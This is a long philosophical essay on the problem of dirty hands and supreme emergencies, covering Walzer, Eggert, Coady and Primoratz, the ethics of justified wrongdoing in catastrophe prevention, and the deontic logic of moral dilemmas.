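# Dirty hands and moral remainder in justified catastrophe prevention

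## What the problem of dirty hands is

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of dirty hands is whether a political leader can be right to break a serious moral rule and still be guilty of a wrong for breaking it. In philosophers' examples, the leader can usually prevent some disaster only by lying, torturing or killing. Such acts raise the problem only when the leader has good reasons for them.

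The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in *Political Action* (1973), which joined a recent argument among three philosophers about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel feared that a person can be left with no innocent option, for instance when only breaching an important principle will avert a catastrophe. R. B. Brandt replied that careful calculation will always show either that one option is right or that the choice does not matter. R. M. Hare attributed the feeling of a dilemma to a clash between the simple precepts of a moral upbringing and the conclusions people reach at a higher level of moral thinking. Walzer thought that the dilemma was real and that politics produces it in its sharpest form.

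### Two cases from 1973

A politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonisation, and he means to keep the promise. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, "or probably knows", the location of several bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, although he often and angrily called torture abominable during his campaign and believes that it is always wrong.

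Walzer does not say whether the bombs are found, and on his account the leader's guilt does not depend on it. In a footnote he rejects the idea, which he finds in Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Humanism and Terror*, that a good result would clear the leader afterwards. The leader is also guilty whether or not the prisoner helped to plan the campaign, because the prisoner may deserve punishment but does not deserve torture.

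In the other, much smaller case, a candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local fixer who can deliver votes. In exchange, the candidate must grant school construction contracts over the next four years. He can hardly bear to discuss the deal, and not necessarily out of squeamishness. He may know that some people support him because they think he does not make such deals, he may suspect his own motives, or he may simply think the deal dishonest. Walzer concludes that the candidate's supporters should hope he overcomes these scruples, and that they should want *him* to make the deal precisely because he has them.

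Both cases rest on the claim that the act is required and yet remains wrong. A leader who refuses to do it and lets the bombs go off may have failed in the duties of his office, but he is guilty if he does it. Walzer means that the leader has committed what he calls a moral crime, not just that he will feel terrible. Augustine's good soldier is melancholy about killing in a just war, but Augustine thought such killing was only sad, not wrong.

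Walzer illustrates the difference with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is rightful, the trick spares innocent soldiers a bad feeling, and nothing is wrong with it. But if a soldier believes the victim is innocent, shoots anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, he never took his belief seriously.

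Linda Eggert's *Dirty Hands Defended* (2023) divides the claim in the same way but describes the wrongness more mildly. On her version, the act is not wrong all things considered, but it still wrongs somebody despite the reasons in its favour. Much of the dispute over whether dirty hands is a coherent idea depends on how strongly one reads the word "wrong".

### The working vocabulary

A *constraint* is a moral rule that holds even when breaking it would bring better results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. To *override* a moral rule is to outweigh it in a given case without cancelling it; overridden rules, in Walzer's phrase, "still stand". A doctor who misses her daughter's wedding to treat train crash victims has overridden her promise to attend, but she still owes her daughter an explanation.

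A *pro tanto wrong* (Latin for "to that extent") is an act that is wrong in a real respect, even if it is permissible all things considered. Someone who reaches a drowning child by taking a stranger's boat without asking does the owner a pro tanto wrong. Philosophers who follow Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that the rescuer *infringes* the owner's right, because he has a justification, whereas a thief would *violate* it.

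The usual justification in these cases is a *lesser-evil justification*, the claim that an act that wrongs someone is morally permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. Eggert uses the standard example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it towards one other person. She grants that turning it is permissible. But the justification is the good of saving five, which has nothing to do with the one person's right to life, so she concludes that the right stays intact and the bystander infringes it.

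The *moral remainder* is whatever the bystander still owes or rightly feels afterwards, such as remorse, or an apology and some attempt at amends to the dead man's family. Eggert does not treat the feelings as proof of a wrong, since feelings can be mistaken, and she gives at least as much weight to duties of rectification. Walzer notes that Robert Nozick made a similar suggestion in 1968, that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may come under a "duty to make reparations".

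### Neither a justification nor an excuse

People usually answer an accusation with a justification or an excuse, and neither suits a leader with dirty hands. Walzer takes the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A justification typically denies fault, as in "I hit him because he was coming at me with a knife." An excuse typically admits fault and pleads for understanding, as in "I hit him, but somebody had drugged my drink." The leader who ordered the torture maintains that the order was right, which sounds like a justification, but he also confesses to a crime. A plain excuse does not fit either, because he knew what he was doing and thinks he had to do it.

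Walzer finds the same mixture in Hamlet's "I must be cruel only to be kind". Hamlet admits the cruelty, pleads that he has no choice, and offers kindness as his reason. But that reason does not justify him completely enough for him to stop calling himself cruel.

C. A. J. Coady objects to this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. He argues that what is justified needs no excuse, so an account that requires both justification and excuse tends to collapse the distinction between them. Tamar Meisels avoids this problem by treating dirty hands as grounds for an excuse only, which Coady thinks is an unlikely reading of the tradition and a much less interesting idea. His objection shows that the leader's position is odd, but it does not refute Walzer. Justification and excuse exclude each other only if a sufficient justification leaves no fault behind, and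 Walzer denies that it removes all fault.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Sartre

Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* (1513) that a man who tries to be good in everything will be ruined among so many who are not good, and that a prince who wants to keep his position must therefore "learn how not to be good". Walzer takes this wording seriously, because the prince would need to learn only a more roundabout way of being good if good results simply justified his cruelties. But Machiavelli never describes what such a prince should think of himself afterwards.

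Walzer turns to the German sociologist Max Weber and his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919). Weber contrasted two ethics. Someone who lives by an ethic of ultimate ends does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who lives by an ethic of responsibility must answer for the foreseeable results of his actions. Weber thought that politicians cannot live by the ethic of ultimate ends because politics works through force. The political theorist Edward Hall, in *Seductions of Power* (2026), quotes Weber's warning that nobody should seek the salvation of his soul in politics. Walzer admires Weber's tragic politician but also distrusts him, because a leader who atones only by suffering in private decides his own punishment.

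The name comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands* (1948). Its Communist leader, Hoederer, admits his hands are filthy up to the elbows and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" In another speech, quoted in Blattberg's *Dirty Hands*, Hoederer tells a young man that purity is an idea for a yogi or a monk. Walzer agrees that nobody governs innocently, but he is disturbed by how sweeping Hoederer's question is, since it gives a leader no reason to ask how much wrong is too much.

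### Fifty years of argument

Walzer returned to the article in 2023 to answer some of his critics, but he had made the biggest changes to the theory himself, much earlier. After the article first appeared, he confined dirty hands to what he calls a supreme emergency, in which the survival of a whole community is at stake. Coady observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the bombs in the apartment buildings fall well short of that standard, and that the ward boss case falls much further short.

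Michael Stocker, like Eggert, finds dirty hands outside politics too. Martin Hollis argued that citizens of a legitimate state share their leaders' dirty hands, because the leaders' authority comes from them. Stephen de Wijze coined the term "tragic remorse" for the feeling that suits a justified wrong, as distinct from regret and ordinary guilt. Kai Nielsen thinks the problem is a muddle. He holds that a leader facing two evils should choose the lesser and should not confuse feeling guilty with being guilty.

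Hall asks whom the theory is for rather than whether it is coherent. He argues that a responsible politician would resist advice to use violence on grounds of necessity, and that citizens who absorb the theory may lose attitudes that help them judge their rulers well. If he is right, the theory could do harm even if it is coherent.

### Corruption, compromise and realism

A corrupt politician also breaks moral rules, but for his own benefit. People with dirty hands, as Eggert describes them, act to fulfil a legitimate responsibility and gain nothing from it. This distinction is clear in theory but harder for politicians to apply to themselves, because success in politics brings power and glory, and Walzer concedes that no politician can serve the public without also serving himself. His candidate has good reason to wonder whether he wants the deal for the sake of the campaign or for his own.

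Ordinary compromise falls outside the idea for a different reason, namely that it often wrongs nobody. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a leader who gives an important ministry to a competent coalition partner although a trusted colleague has better credentials. The colleague is disappointed and the leader is sorry, but the choice is not immoral. Coady also sets aside a harder kind of case, which Jennifer Rubenstein has studied. Armed factions in refugee camps sometimes live off the food and medicine that aid agencies provide, so that staying prolongs the fighting and leaving abandons the hungry. Rubenstein describes the agencies as having "spattered" hands, because they do not themselves intend any harm.

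Philosophers disagree more about whether dirty hands are a kind of moral dilemma. Blattberg treats dirty hands as the theme of moral dilemmas applied to politics. Coady distinguishes the two because in a true dilemma the moral case against each option is equally strong, whereas dirty-hands theorists always hold that one course is necessary. His distinction fits Walzer's 1973 cases, since Walzer has no doubt that the candidate should make the deal.

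The most important difference between dirty-hands theorists and political realists, who look like their closest relatives, is over whether morality bears on every decision. E. H. Carr described the realist view of foreign affairs as the view that "no ethical standards are applicable to relations between states". Coady calls morality comprehensive if it bears on every decision, and dominant if it defeats every other kind of reason. Realists tend to deny that it is comprehensive. A dirty-hands theorist accepts that morality bears on the decision to torture and, on one reading, denies only that it always defeats other reasons. (On another reading, morality conflicts with itself, and a duty to protect the public defeats a duty to the prisoner.) So a realist in the colonial capital could give the same order on the same evidence and feel no deep remorse. Walzer's leader has to admit to a crime.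 Walzer writes that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", meaning that the public can tell him from a mere politician by this admission.

### From the emergency to the next decision

A society judging an order like the one in the colonial capital would first have to ask how grave, near and certain a danger must be before anyone may consider breaking the rule. If there was no such danger, the order was simply a crime, not a case of dirty hands. Otherwise, the society would still have to explain how the danger could override the prisoner's right without cancelling it.

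Guilt is also difficult to assign, because the leader did not act alone. An interrogator carried out the order, and voters put the leader in a position to give it. The leader might be punished, although Walzer remarks that there is rarely an executioner waiting for politicians with dirty hands. The order was probably illegal as well. An official may break the law openly and ask for approval afterwards, or look for a power that a legislature granted in advance. The prisoner only "probably" knew where the bombs were, and if he knew nothing, he has a strong claim to an apology and compensation.

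All this may also affect the next leader, who could learn that breaking the rule brings a heavy burden, or that the burden is bearable. Walzer thought this important because politicians can never be certain that overriding a rule is the best way to get the results they want, and the rest of us do not want them to override rules "too quickly or too often".

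## When a catastrophe is said to override a moral rule

In 1973 Walzer set no minimum for how grave a danger must be to justify breaking a serious moral rule. He accepted torture to find bombs in a few apartment buildings, and a corrupt deal to win an important election. Four years later, in a book about war, he set a very high minimum.

Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that armies may not aim at non-combatants, people who take no part in the fighting. He treats this immunity as a right that everyone has, so a general cannot set it aside just because attacking civilians would shorten the war. But he allows an exception in what Churchill called a "supreme emergency", a danger that is both extremely grave and imminent.

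### How grave and how close

For Walzer, the danger must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He lists what defeat can mean, from a minor border change through heavy indemnities and the loss of independence to the exile or murder of millions. He does not say exactly where on this list the exception begins, but most defeats fall short of it, and he distrusts wartime claims that every enemy threatens civilisation.

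In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Alex Bellamy (2004) takes closeness to require that the danger already be present and that it leave the leaders no other way of fighting and winning.

Stanley Baldwin had defended a looser view in 1932, that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer answers that people often have a duty to accept risks, even of death, rather than strike at the innocent. Someone fighting off a murderer, for instance, may attack only the murderer. Walzer admits that he is not sure he can explain why a government may do more. He thinks the reason cannot be numbers, because large nations would then have permissions that small ones lack. He falls back on the thought that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred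 is "literally unbearable". Leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but not their countrymen.

Walzer tied dirty hands to the supreme emergency exception in his later essay "Emergency Ethics", reprinted in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ruled them out for any danger short of "communal death". In 1973 he had written that getting one's hands dirty in politics was "often right", but by the later standard, both politicians in his 1973 examples should have refused to do so.

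### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is the British air campaign against Germany. In June 1940 a directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing and required crews to identify their targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command was told simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points were built-up areas and explicitly not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then wrote a memorandum that made working-class housing the prime target. He thought the raids could leave a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

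Churchill defended the raids on the radio as retaliation for the Blitz. Walzer rejects reprisal and revenge as reasons, and he cites a 1941 poll in which about three-quarters of people in barely bombed rural counties wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London. He takes the military reason more seriously. Bomber Command was the only offensive weapon Britain had while Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. But its planes could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that fewer than one in four of those sent out dropped their bombs within five miles of the target.

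Walzer imagines that he is in power and that Germany's eventual defeat would be far less likely without the bombing of cities. He would have to "wager this determinate crime" against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory. He thinks he should make the wager if he has studied the case, taken the best advice, and looked for alternatives, and if he is not hysterical or self-serving.

Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the justified bombing ending at about the close of 1941. On either date, the exception covers only the beginning of a campaign that continued almost to the end of the war, and Cherwell's plan to bomb working-class districts came when the emergency was ending or already over. Walzer condemns the later raids, the fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombs. He thinks the British decision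 was the crucial precedent for the attacks on Japan.

Bellamy objects that Britain was not alone in 1940, because it had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and that bombing cities was poor strategy. He argues that leaders in an emergency can attack military targets and accept greater risks to nearby civilians, so long as they foresee those deaths without intending them. Walzer had already conceded much of the history. He calls his own reconstruction a "morally important fantasy" and reports that many experts think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. Bellamy's history therefore deprives the principle of its one real case, but does not refute it. Igor Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, accepts an exception of Walzer's general kind and still calls the bombing an "utterly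 indefensible and unmitigated atrocity". Bellamy also makes the much stronger claim that a better alternative always exists, which a single campaign cannot establish.

Bellamy also accuses Walzer of contradicting himself, because a theory built on individual rights lets the defence of a community outweigh them. Walzer does speak of a "utilitarianism of extremity". Primoratz replies that a theory can count consequences in extreme cases without holding that only consequences count. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (William Lund, 2011) also defends the exception as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the value Walzer places on political community.

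Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer's ethics of war, tries to keep the rule free of exceptions by calling the bombing wrong but excusable. A country in mortal danger, he says, acts on animal instinct. This is hard to reconcile with how governments work. As Primoratz points out, political and military committees discuss such plans, and the records of the British decision show that the people involved could weigh their options.

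### Whose survival, and the survival of what

Walzer writes sometimes of the lives of a community's members and sometimes of its way of life, and Coady complains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he conflates the two. A foreign occupier may restrict speech and worship and reduce the inhabitants to second-class citizens, but communities have adapted to such regimes and sometimes flourished under them. Coady doubts that anyone may slaughter innocent people to avoid such an occupation. He adds that a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British, although Walzer counts them as facing a supreme emergency. Walzer could answer that a Nazi victory threatened other peoples with extermination, and that Britain stood in the way. But this answer does not support his further claim that a threat to the freedom of one community is enough for a supreme emergency.

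A way of life also includes moral principles. Coady cites the diary of Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen. A fellow Marxist there argued that the need to survive had displaced morality in the camp. Levy-Haas disagreed, because she thought that accepting this would mean betraying her principles to save her life. If she was right, a community that massacres civilians to preserve its way of life destroys part of what it wanted to preserve.

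Coady also complains that Walzer favours states. In an essay on terrorism, Walzer treats the insurgents' plea that they had no alternative as a pretence, but he is not suspicious when a government makes the same plea. Walzer later allowed, in 2004, that terrorism might be justified against genocidal oppression. In 2006 he imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s and said the attacks would have been excusable if they had been likely to stop the mass murder.

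Coady thinks that if insurgents may claim the exception, it is hard to deny it to corporations or desperate individuals, and that an exception open to everyone is no longer rare. He would deny it to everyone, including states. Primoratz would allow it only to peoples, whether or not they have a state, because a people gives its members a shared past and future in a way that a corporation does not.

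It is also unclear whether the enemy may use the same exception, a question Jeremy Waldron takes up in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*. Primoratz quotes Stephen Nathanson's remark that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as "an ultimate threat to everything decent" in their own lives. If the exception depends on how threatened people feel, both sides will qualify for it.

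### Where the line falls

Deontological moral theories accept constraints. In *threshold deontology*, a constraint holds only until the harm at stake reaches some level. Critics find the level arbitrary. Suppose that for torture it is 1,000 deaths. An official may not torture a prisoner to save 999 people from a bomb in a building, but he may once one more person walks in. The newcomer has no stronger claim to rescue than anybody already inside, yet his arrival makes it permissible to torture the prisoner.

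Defenders can reply that a threshold can exist without being exact, as many real boundaries do. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. But this reply doesn't much help the official, who has to decide now whether the threshold has been reached.

Walzer avoids the problem of the extra person by looking at the kind of loss rather than the number of deaths, but he must then say which kinds qualify. Primoratz finds four answers in his writings: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism across a continent, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz considers the first unintelligible, because inmates and guards went on making moral judgements even in the Nazi and Soviet camps. The last is far too broad if it covers a state's loss of independence.

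His own view permits deliberate attacks on civilians only to prevent what he calls a *moral disaster*, meaning the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because the word covers too many conditions and because enslaved people can hope to be freed.

This is much tighter than Walzer's standard, but it has its own difficulties. Expelled peoples can also hope to return, so the reason for leaving out enslavement seems to count against including expulsion. The emphasis on peoples also produces strange comparisons. The murder of a people of 5,000 would qualify, but a bomb that killed five million city residents from many nations apparently would not, since no people would disappear.

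### Dangers that have no enemy, or are far away

These writers mostly discuss war, but a pandemic can kill as many people as an army without anyone intending it, and perhaps so could an AI system that its makers cannot control. Suppose a deadly new virus is spreading in one valley, and a government can contain it only by sealing the valley and leaving many healthy people there to die.

On Walzer's account, it matters less than one might expect whether a catastrophe comes from an enemy. He rejects the comfort many people took in the fact that the bombed cities were German and some of the victims were Nazis, because German civilians had the same rights as French ones. If the German government's guilt did not weaken the rights of German children, only the danger could justify killing them, and an equal danger from a virus should justify as much.

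It is less clear that a virus could be an equal danger. For Walzer, Nazism was so grave partly because of its cruelty to those who survived, and a virus does not dominate its survivors. Natural disasters count for less if the gravity lies in domination, but they count the same if it lies in the end of a community. The term "dirty hands" may not fit either. According to Primoratz, de Wijze reserves it for cases in which wrongdoers have created the situation and the leader ends up furthering their project. By that definition, the government that seals the valley might do a justified wrong without getting dirty hands.

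Walzer does not clearly say whether his test covers a distant danger that can be prevented only now. Distance alone seems to rule such a danger out, because he explains the common unease about preventive war by saying that people want to wait until they are threatened, "because only then can we rightly fight". But he was writing about wars, where a danger and the last chance to prevent it usually arrive together. An asteroid that will strike in thirty years, but that engineers can deflect only this year, would meet one of the two demands that Bellamy finds in closeness and not the other.

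Walzer does suggest that milder measures may be justified earlier. In his 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, he accepts embargoes, weapons inspections and no-fly zones against a regime that is only likely to commit aggression or massacre, although he rejects preventive war against it. Perhaps a danger too distant to override the ban on killing the innocent can still override a minor rule.

### Multiplying the chance by the loss

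One way to handle an uncertain danger is to multiply. Let *p* be the chance that the catastrophe is coming, *q* the chance that the forbidden act would prevent it when nothing else would, and *L* the loss if it happens. The product is the loss that the act would prevent on average, and the act passes if the product exceeds a threshold *T*:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *T*

In ticking-bomb stories, *p* and *q* are usually 1 or close to it. The philosopher Henry Shue, who had once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, later called this kind of reasoning "dreamland", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Outside such stories, both numbers are lower and often unknown. Walzer thinks it "makes no sense" to put figures on them for 1940. But he also treats the chance as a matter of degree, since he says the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory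 appeared without it.

The trouble with multiplying is that *L* has no upper limit. The figures below are invented, and *T* is 500,000 lives.

| Danger | *p* | *q* | *L* (lives) | *p* × *q* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army about to massacre a nation | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 million | 1 million |
| A remote threat to everyone now alive | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 8 billion | 80 |
| The same remote threat, counting future generations | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 million billion | 100 million |

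The act passes in the army case and fails in the remote-threat case. If we count future generations, the act in the remote-threat case passes by a factor of two hundred, although the evidence for the danger is no stronger. Raising *T* helps only until someone describes a larger loss, so a rule that gives way at *T* does not constrain anyone.

This objection applies when the precaution is killing or torturing someone, whose loss is certain. Spending money to guard against unlikely disasters is still often wise, and it wrongs nobody.

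Walzer's two conditions must each be met, so a danger that is "serious but not close" fails, however serious it is. In symbols, *p*, *q* and *L* must each reach a minimum, whereas in a product a surplus in one could make up for a shortage in another. This blocks the argument from future generations.

Walzer and Primoratz disagree about how high *q* must be. Walzer allows a leader to wager on the best advice available. Primoratz insists that the reasons for thinking that the act will work, and that nothing else will, "must be very strong indeed", because the victims of the wager are innocent. His standard would surely rule out the attack in the first row of the table, which has only a one-in-five chance of stopping the massacre. Elsewhere he asks whether the risk of setting a bad precedent would be a good moral reason for a people to submit to extermination, and he plainly thinks it would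 not. The same people might object that a low chance of success is not a good reason either.

### False alarms

Leaders mostly learn about a danger from advisers, and advisers make mistakes. Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is real, and advisers call the forbidden act necessary in 90 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 10,000 alarms, they would call the act necessary in 90 of the 100 real cases and 990 of the 9,900 false ones. So only 90 of those 1,080 judgements, or about 8 per cent, would be correct.

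These advisers are right nine times out of ten in both kinds of case, but most of their declarations are false because real catastrophes are rare. A government that acted on every declaration would act twelve times for each real emergency, and twenty-four times for each catastrophe it prevented if the act works only half the time. If each act kills 1,000 innocent people, the policy kills 24,000 for each catastrophe prevented, which is more than it saves unless the catastrophes would have killed more than that.

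Nobody knows the true rates, and some alarms have far better evidence than others. In the summer of 1940 anyone could see that the German army had defeated France. But there are reasons to think that false declarations are common. In passages that Primoratz discusses, Nathanson argues that people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have used the phrase after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which in his view fell far short of Walzer's standard. Edward Hall and the political theorist Judith Shklar distrust leaders' claims of necessity in general.

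The Iraq war of 2003 shows how an alarm can be false even when the enemy is real. The most important of the American government's reasons was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or would soon be able to make them. Walzer wrote three years later that the embargo, the inspections and the no-fly zones had in fact prevented this, and that the war was therefore unnecessary. (The war was not a supreme emergency in his sense, since the question was whether to fight at all.)

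Primoratz answers such worries by saying that people can misapply any moral rule. That is true, but the arithmetic matters more for this rule than for most, because a mistake kills people who had a right to live. A possible remedy is to require a second adviser, just as reliable and fully independent, to agree before the government acts. This would raise the share of true declarations from 8 to 45 per cent. Requiring a third would raise it to 88 per cent, but the government would then miss 27 of every 100 real emergencies, instead of the 10 it misses with one adviser. These figures hold only if the advisers are independent, and officials who read the same intelligence reports and answer to the same leader usually are not.

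## How an act can be justified and still wrong

Suppose there really are bombs in apartment buildings, a prisoner knows where they are, and he will talk in time if someone tortures him. Even if all of this is certain, a logical problem remains. Walzer claims that an act can be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms" and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. To a critic, this sounds like a contradiction.

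Philosophers have turned this complaint into a short proof. They usually aim it at moral dilemmas, in which someone ought to do each of two things and cannot do both, but it is easy to apply to the leader in the colonial capital.

### A contradiction in seven lines

Let A stand for finding the bombs in time and B for leaving the prisoner unharmed.

1. The leader ought to do A.
2. The leader ought to do B.
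3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. Anyone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.
6. The leader ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. It is not the case that the leader ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of lines 1 to 5 must be false. Philosophers call line 4 the agglomeration principle, and line 5 is the maxim that "ought" implies "can". If O means "ought to do" and C means "can do", line 4 is (O*A* & O*B*) → O(*A* & *B*), and line 5 is O*A* → C*A*.

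There is no contradiction without those two principles. As Terrance McConnell explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the negation of "he ought to do A" is "it is not the case that he ought to do A", which is a different claim from "he ought not to do A". Ruth Marcus counts a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The leader's duties meet that standard, because in a world without bombs the leader could both protect the residents and leave the prisoner alone. McConnell remarks that this is no comfort to someone who has to choose in this world.

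### Which line to give up

Bernard Williams rejected line 4 in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). His example is Agamemnon, who learns from a seer that he must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess who is delaying his expedition against Troy. As a commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill his daughter. Williams points out that a person in this position thinks he ought to do *each* of these things, and could do either one, but does not think he ought to do both.

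Dropping line 4 altogether would also block conclusions we should accept, as Beirlaen (2011) shows in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* with an example from the logician John Horty. Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform some other service for his country. He is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the other service, but we can only conclude this by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore lets obligations combine only when the person can satisfy both. Smith can satisfy both, so the conclusion about him still follows, but line 6 doesn't follow because the leader cannot satisfy both obligations. Anyone who accepts line 5 already has a reason for this restriction, though it may look ad hoc.

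E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up line 5 instead. They can appeal to cases that don't involve dilemmas, such as a borrower who gambles away his repayment on the morning it is due. He can no longer pay, but he still ought to. However, he caused his own inability to pay, and Walzer's leader did not plant the bombs, so the example may not extend to the leader.

Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist keep both principles and reject line 1 or line 2. According to Fives (2024), Williams traced this to what he called the "morality system", in which the weaker of two conflicting demands is cancelled, not just defeated. On that view, Agamemnon had only one obligation all along.

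A second proof uses neither line 4 nor line 5. It assumes that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, and that if a person ought to do something, he also ought to do whatever it unavoidably involves. The leader ought to find the bombs, and he cannot find them without torture, so he ought to torture the prisoner. But he also ought not to torture him, which contradicts the first assumption. McConnell thinks these two assumptions have a better claim to be true by definition than lines 4 and 5. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second, and a puzzle supports them. A passer-by ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten, and he cannot do so unless robbers have beaten the man, but it hardly follows that the robbers ought to have beaten him. The puzzle disappears if we apply the assumption only to what the person himself must do. The proof still applies to the leader, because he himself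 must order the torture.

### Verdicts and claims

Neither proof refutes the idea of dirty hands, because people use "ought" in two ways. They may mean a verdict on what to do, all things considered, or a claim that somebody has on them.

Imagine a man who has £100 and owes £100 to each of two friends. As a matter of claims, he ought to pay both. He cannot pay the full £200 but still owes it, so line 5 is false for claims. As a matter of verdicts, perhaps he ought to pay the friend who is about to lose her flat. Then he ought not to pay the other friend today, so line 2 is false for verdicts. Neither reading produces a contradiction. The unpaid friend may agree with the verdict, but he is still owed his £100, even though someone else needed it more.

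The leader's case has the same structure. Walzer is confident that the leader ought not to leave the prisoner alone, so line 2 is false as a verdict. It is still true as a statement of the prisoner's claim. The second proof also fails, because the torture is obligatory as a verdict and forbidden only by the prisoner's claim.

This makes the idea coherent, but it may also make it weaker. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, observes that the less we mean by calling an act wrong, the less it matters whether genuine dilemmas exist. He himself means a lot by it, since he takes a wrong act to be a proper ground for recrimination, condemnation, blame or guilt. Coady insists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that dirty-hands theorists mean the whole act is wrong, not just wrong in some respects. If he is right, talk of verdicts and claims does not address their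 view. Walzer's words "in utilitarian terms" suggest that he was not asserting a flat contradiction, but he did want the leader to be guilty, which is more than still owing something.

In *When the Heavens Fall* (2023), Lisa Tessman has another way to explain this, which she takes from Thomas Nagel. The leader faces two questions, what ought to happen and what he ought to do, and the answers can differ without contradicting each other. But she thinks such answers cannot be compared at all, so no verdict that takes everything into account would make sense. If she is right, Walzer cannot be confident that the leader should give the order.

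### Eggert's defence

Eggert thinks the milder sense of "wrong" is enough, so that the order can be a pro tanto wrong and still be permissible. Her critics can accept this as a definition, but they deny that the duty still exists to be breached once stronger reasons have outweighed it.

She replies that nothing has removed the duty. Her reply has some force, though a critic might say that the need to save the residents removed it. A boxer loses his right not to be hit by waiving it, and a murderer, on many accounts, loses his right against defensive force by forfeiting it. Eggert stipulates that victims in dirty-hands cases have neither waived nor forfeited their rights. The needs of strangers may give someone a reason to act against a right, but it is much less obvious how they could remove it. Thomson's distinction depends on this point, because nobody can infringe a right that no longer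 exists.

Tessman holds that some outweighed duties lapse while others remain binding. She calls a moral requirement *negotiable* if something else can replace what is lost by violating it, or if people should expect to bear such a loss in an ordinary life and the resulting good makes up for it. The requirement to keep a trivial promise is negotiable, and it lapses when the promise is broken to help someone in serious need. The requirement to protect the life of someone in one's care may be non-negotiable, in which case it remains binding even when it is impossible to meet. This distinction seems to fit most people's judgements better than the view that every outweighed duty remains binding, although Tessman admits that the line is not sharp.

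Eggert also answers three attempts to show that the leader faces no conflict. One draws on Isaiah Berlin, who read Machiavelli as describing two whole moralities, one for private life and one for rulers. A prince who has chosen the rulers' morality breaks none of its rules when he is cruel for the good of the state, so his hands stay clean. Eggert objects that political values also conflict with each other, as peace does with justice. The colonial capital is an example, because a state's duty not to torture its prisoners is just as political as its duty to protect its residents.

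Other critics accept a single morality but think that politicians have a special duty to produce good results. On this view, a leader who sacrifices one person for many is simply doing his job. Eggert points out that many other jobs also put results first, and that this account leaves out the wrong to the victim. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will protest that he counts the prisoner's pain in full. But he counts it only as a bad outcome, and does not separately count the injustice to this particular man. Eggert grants that he could still deny that there is any remainder, and says only that his account "would be missing something". This gives people who do not already share that intuition little reason to accept it.

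Coady's stronger objection to the appeal to a politician's job is that the duties of a job normally give way in an emergency. He mentions a counsellor at the University of California at Berkeley whose client planned to kill his former girlfriend. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, but they only investigated, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family as well. In that case, a professional duty gave way to general morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that defenders of dirty hands need the reverse, an emergency in which general morality gives way to the duties of a job.

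The remaining attempt, specificationism, holds that a complete statement of a right includes its exceptions. The prisoner would have a right against torture except when torture is necessary to prevent a massacre, so a leader who had to torture him would breach no right. There would be no infringements, because every breach of a right would be an unjustified violation. Eggert objects that such rights cannot guide anyone, because the leader would have to work out whether the torture was justified before he could say whether the prisoner had a right against it. A specificationist may accept this and say that people's interests guide the decision and rights are only the result. But then he must explain why an innocent victim has a complaint against the leader afterwards and has not merely suffered bad luck.

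### The case for clean hands

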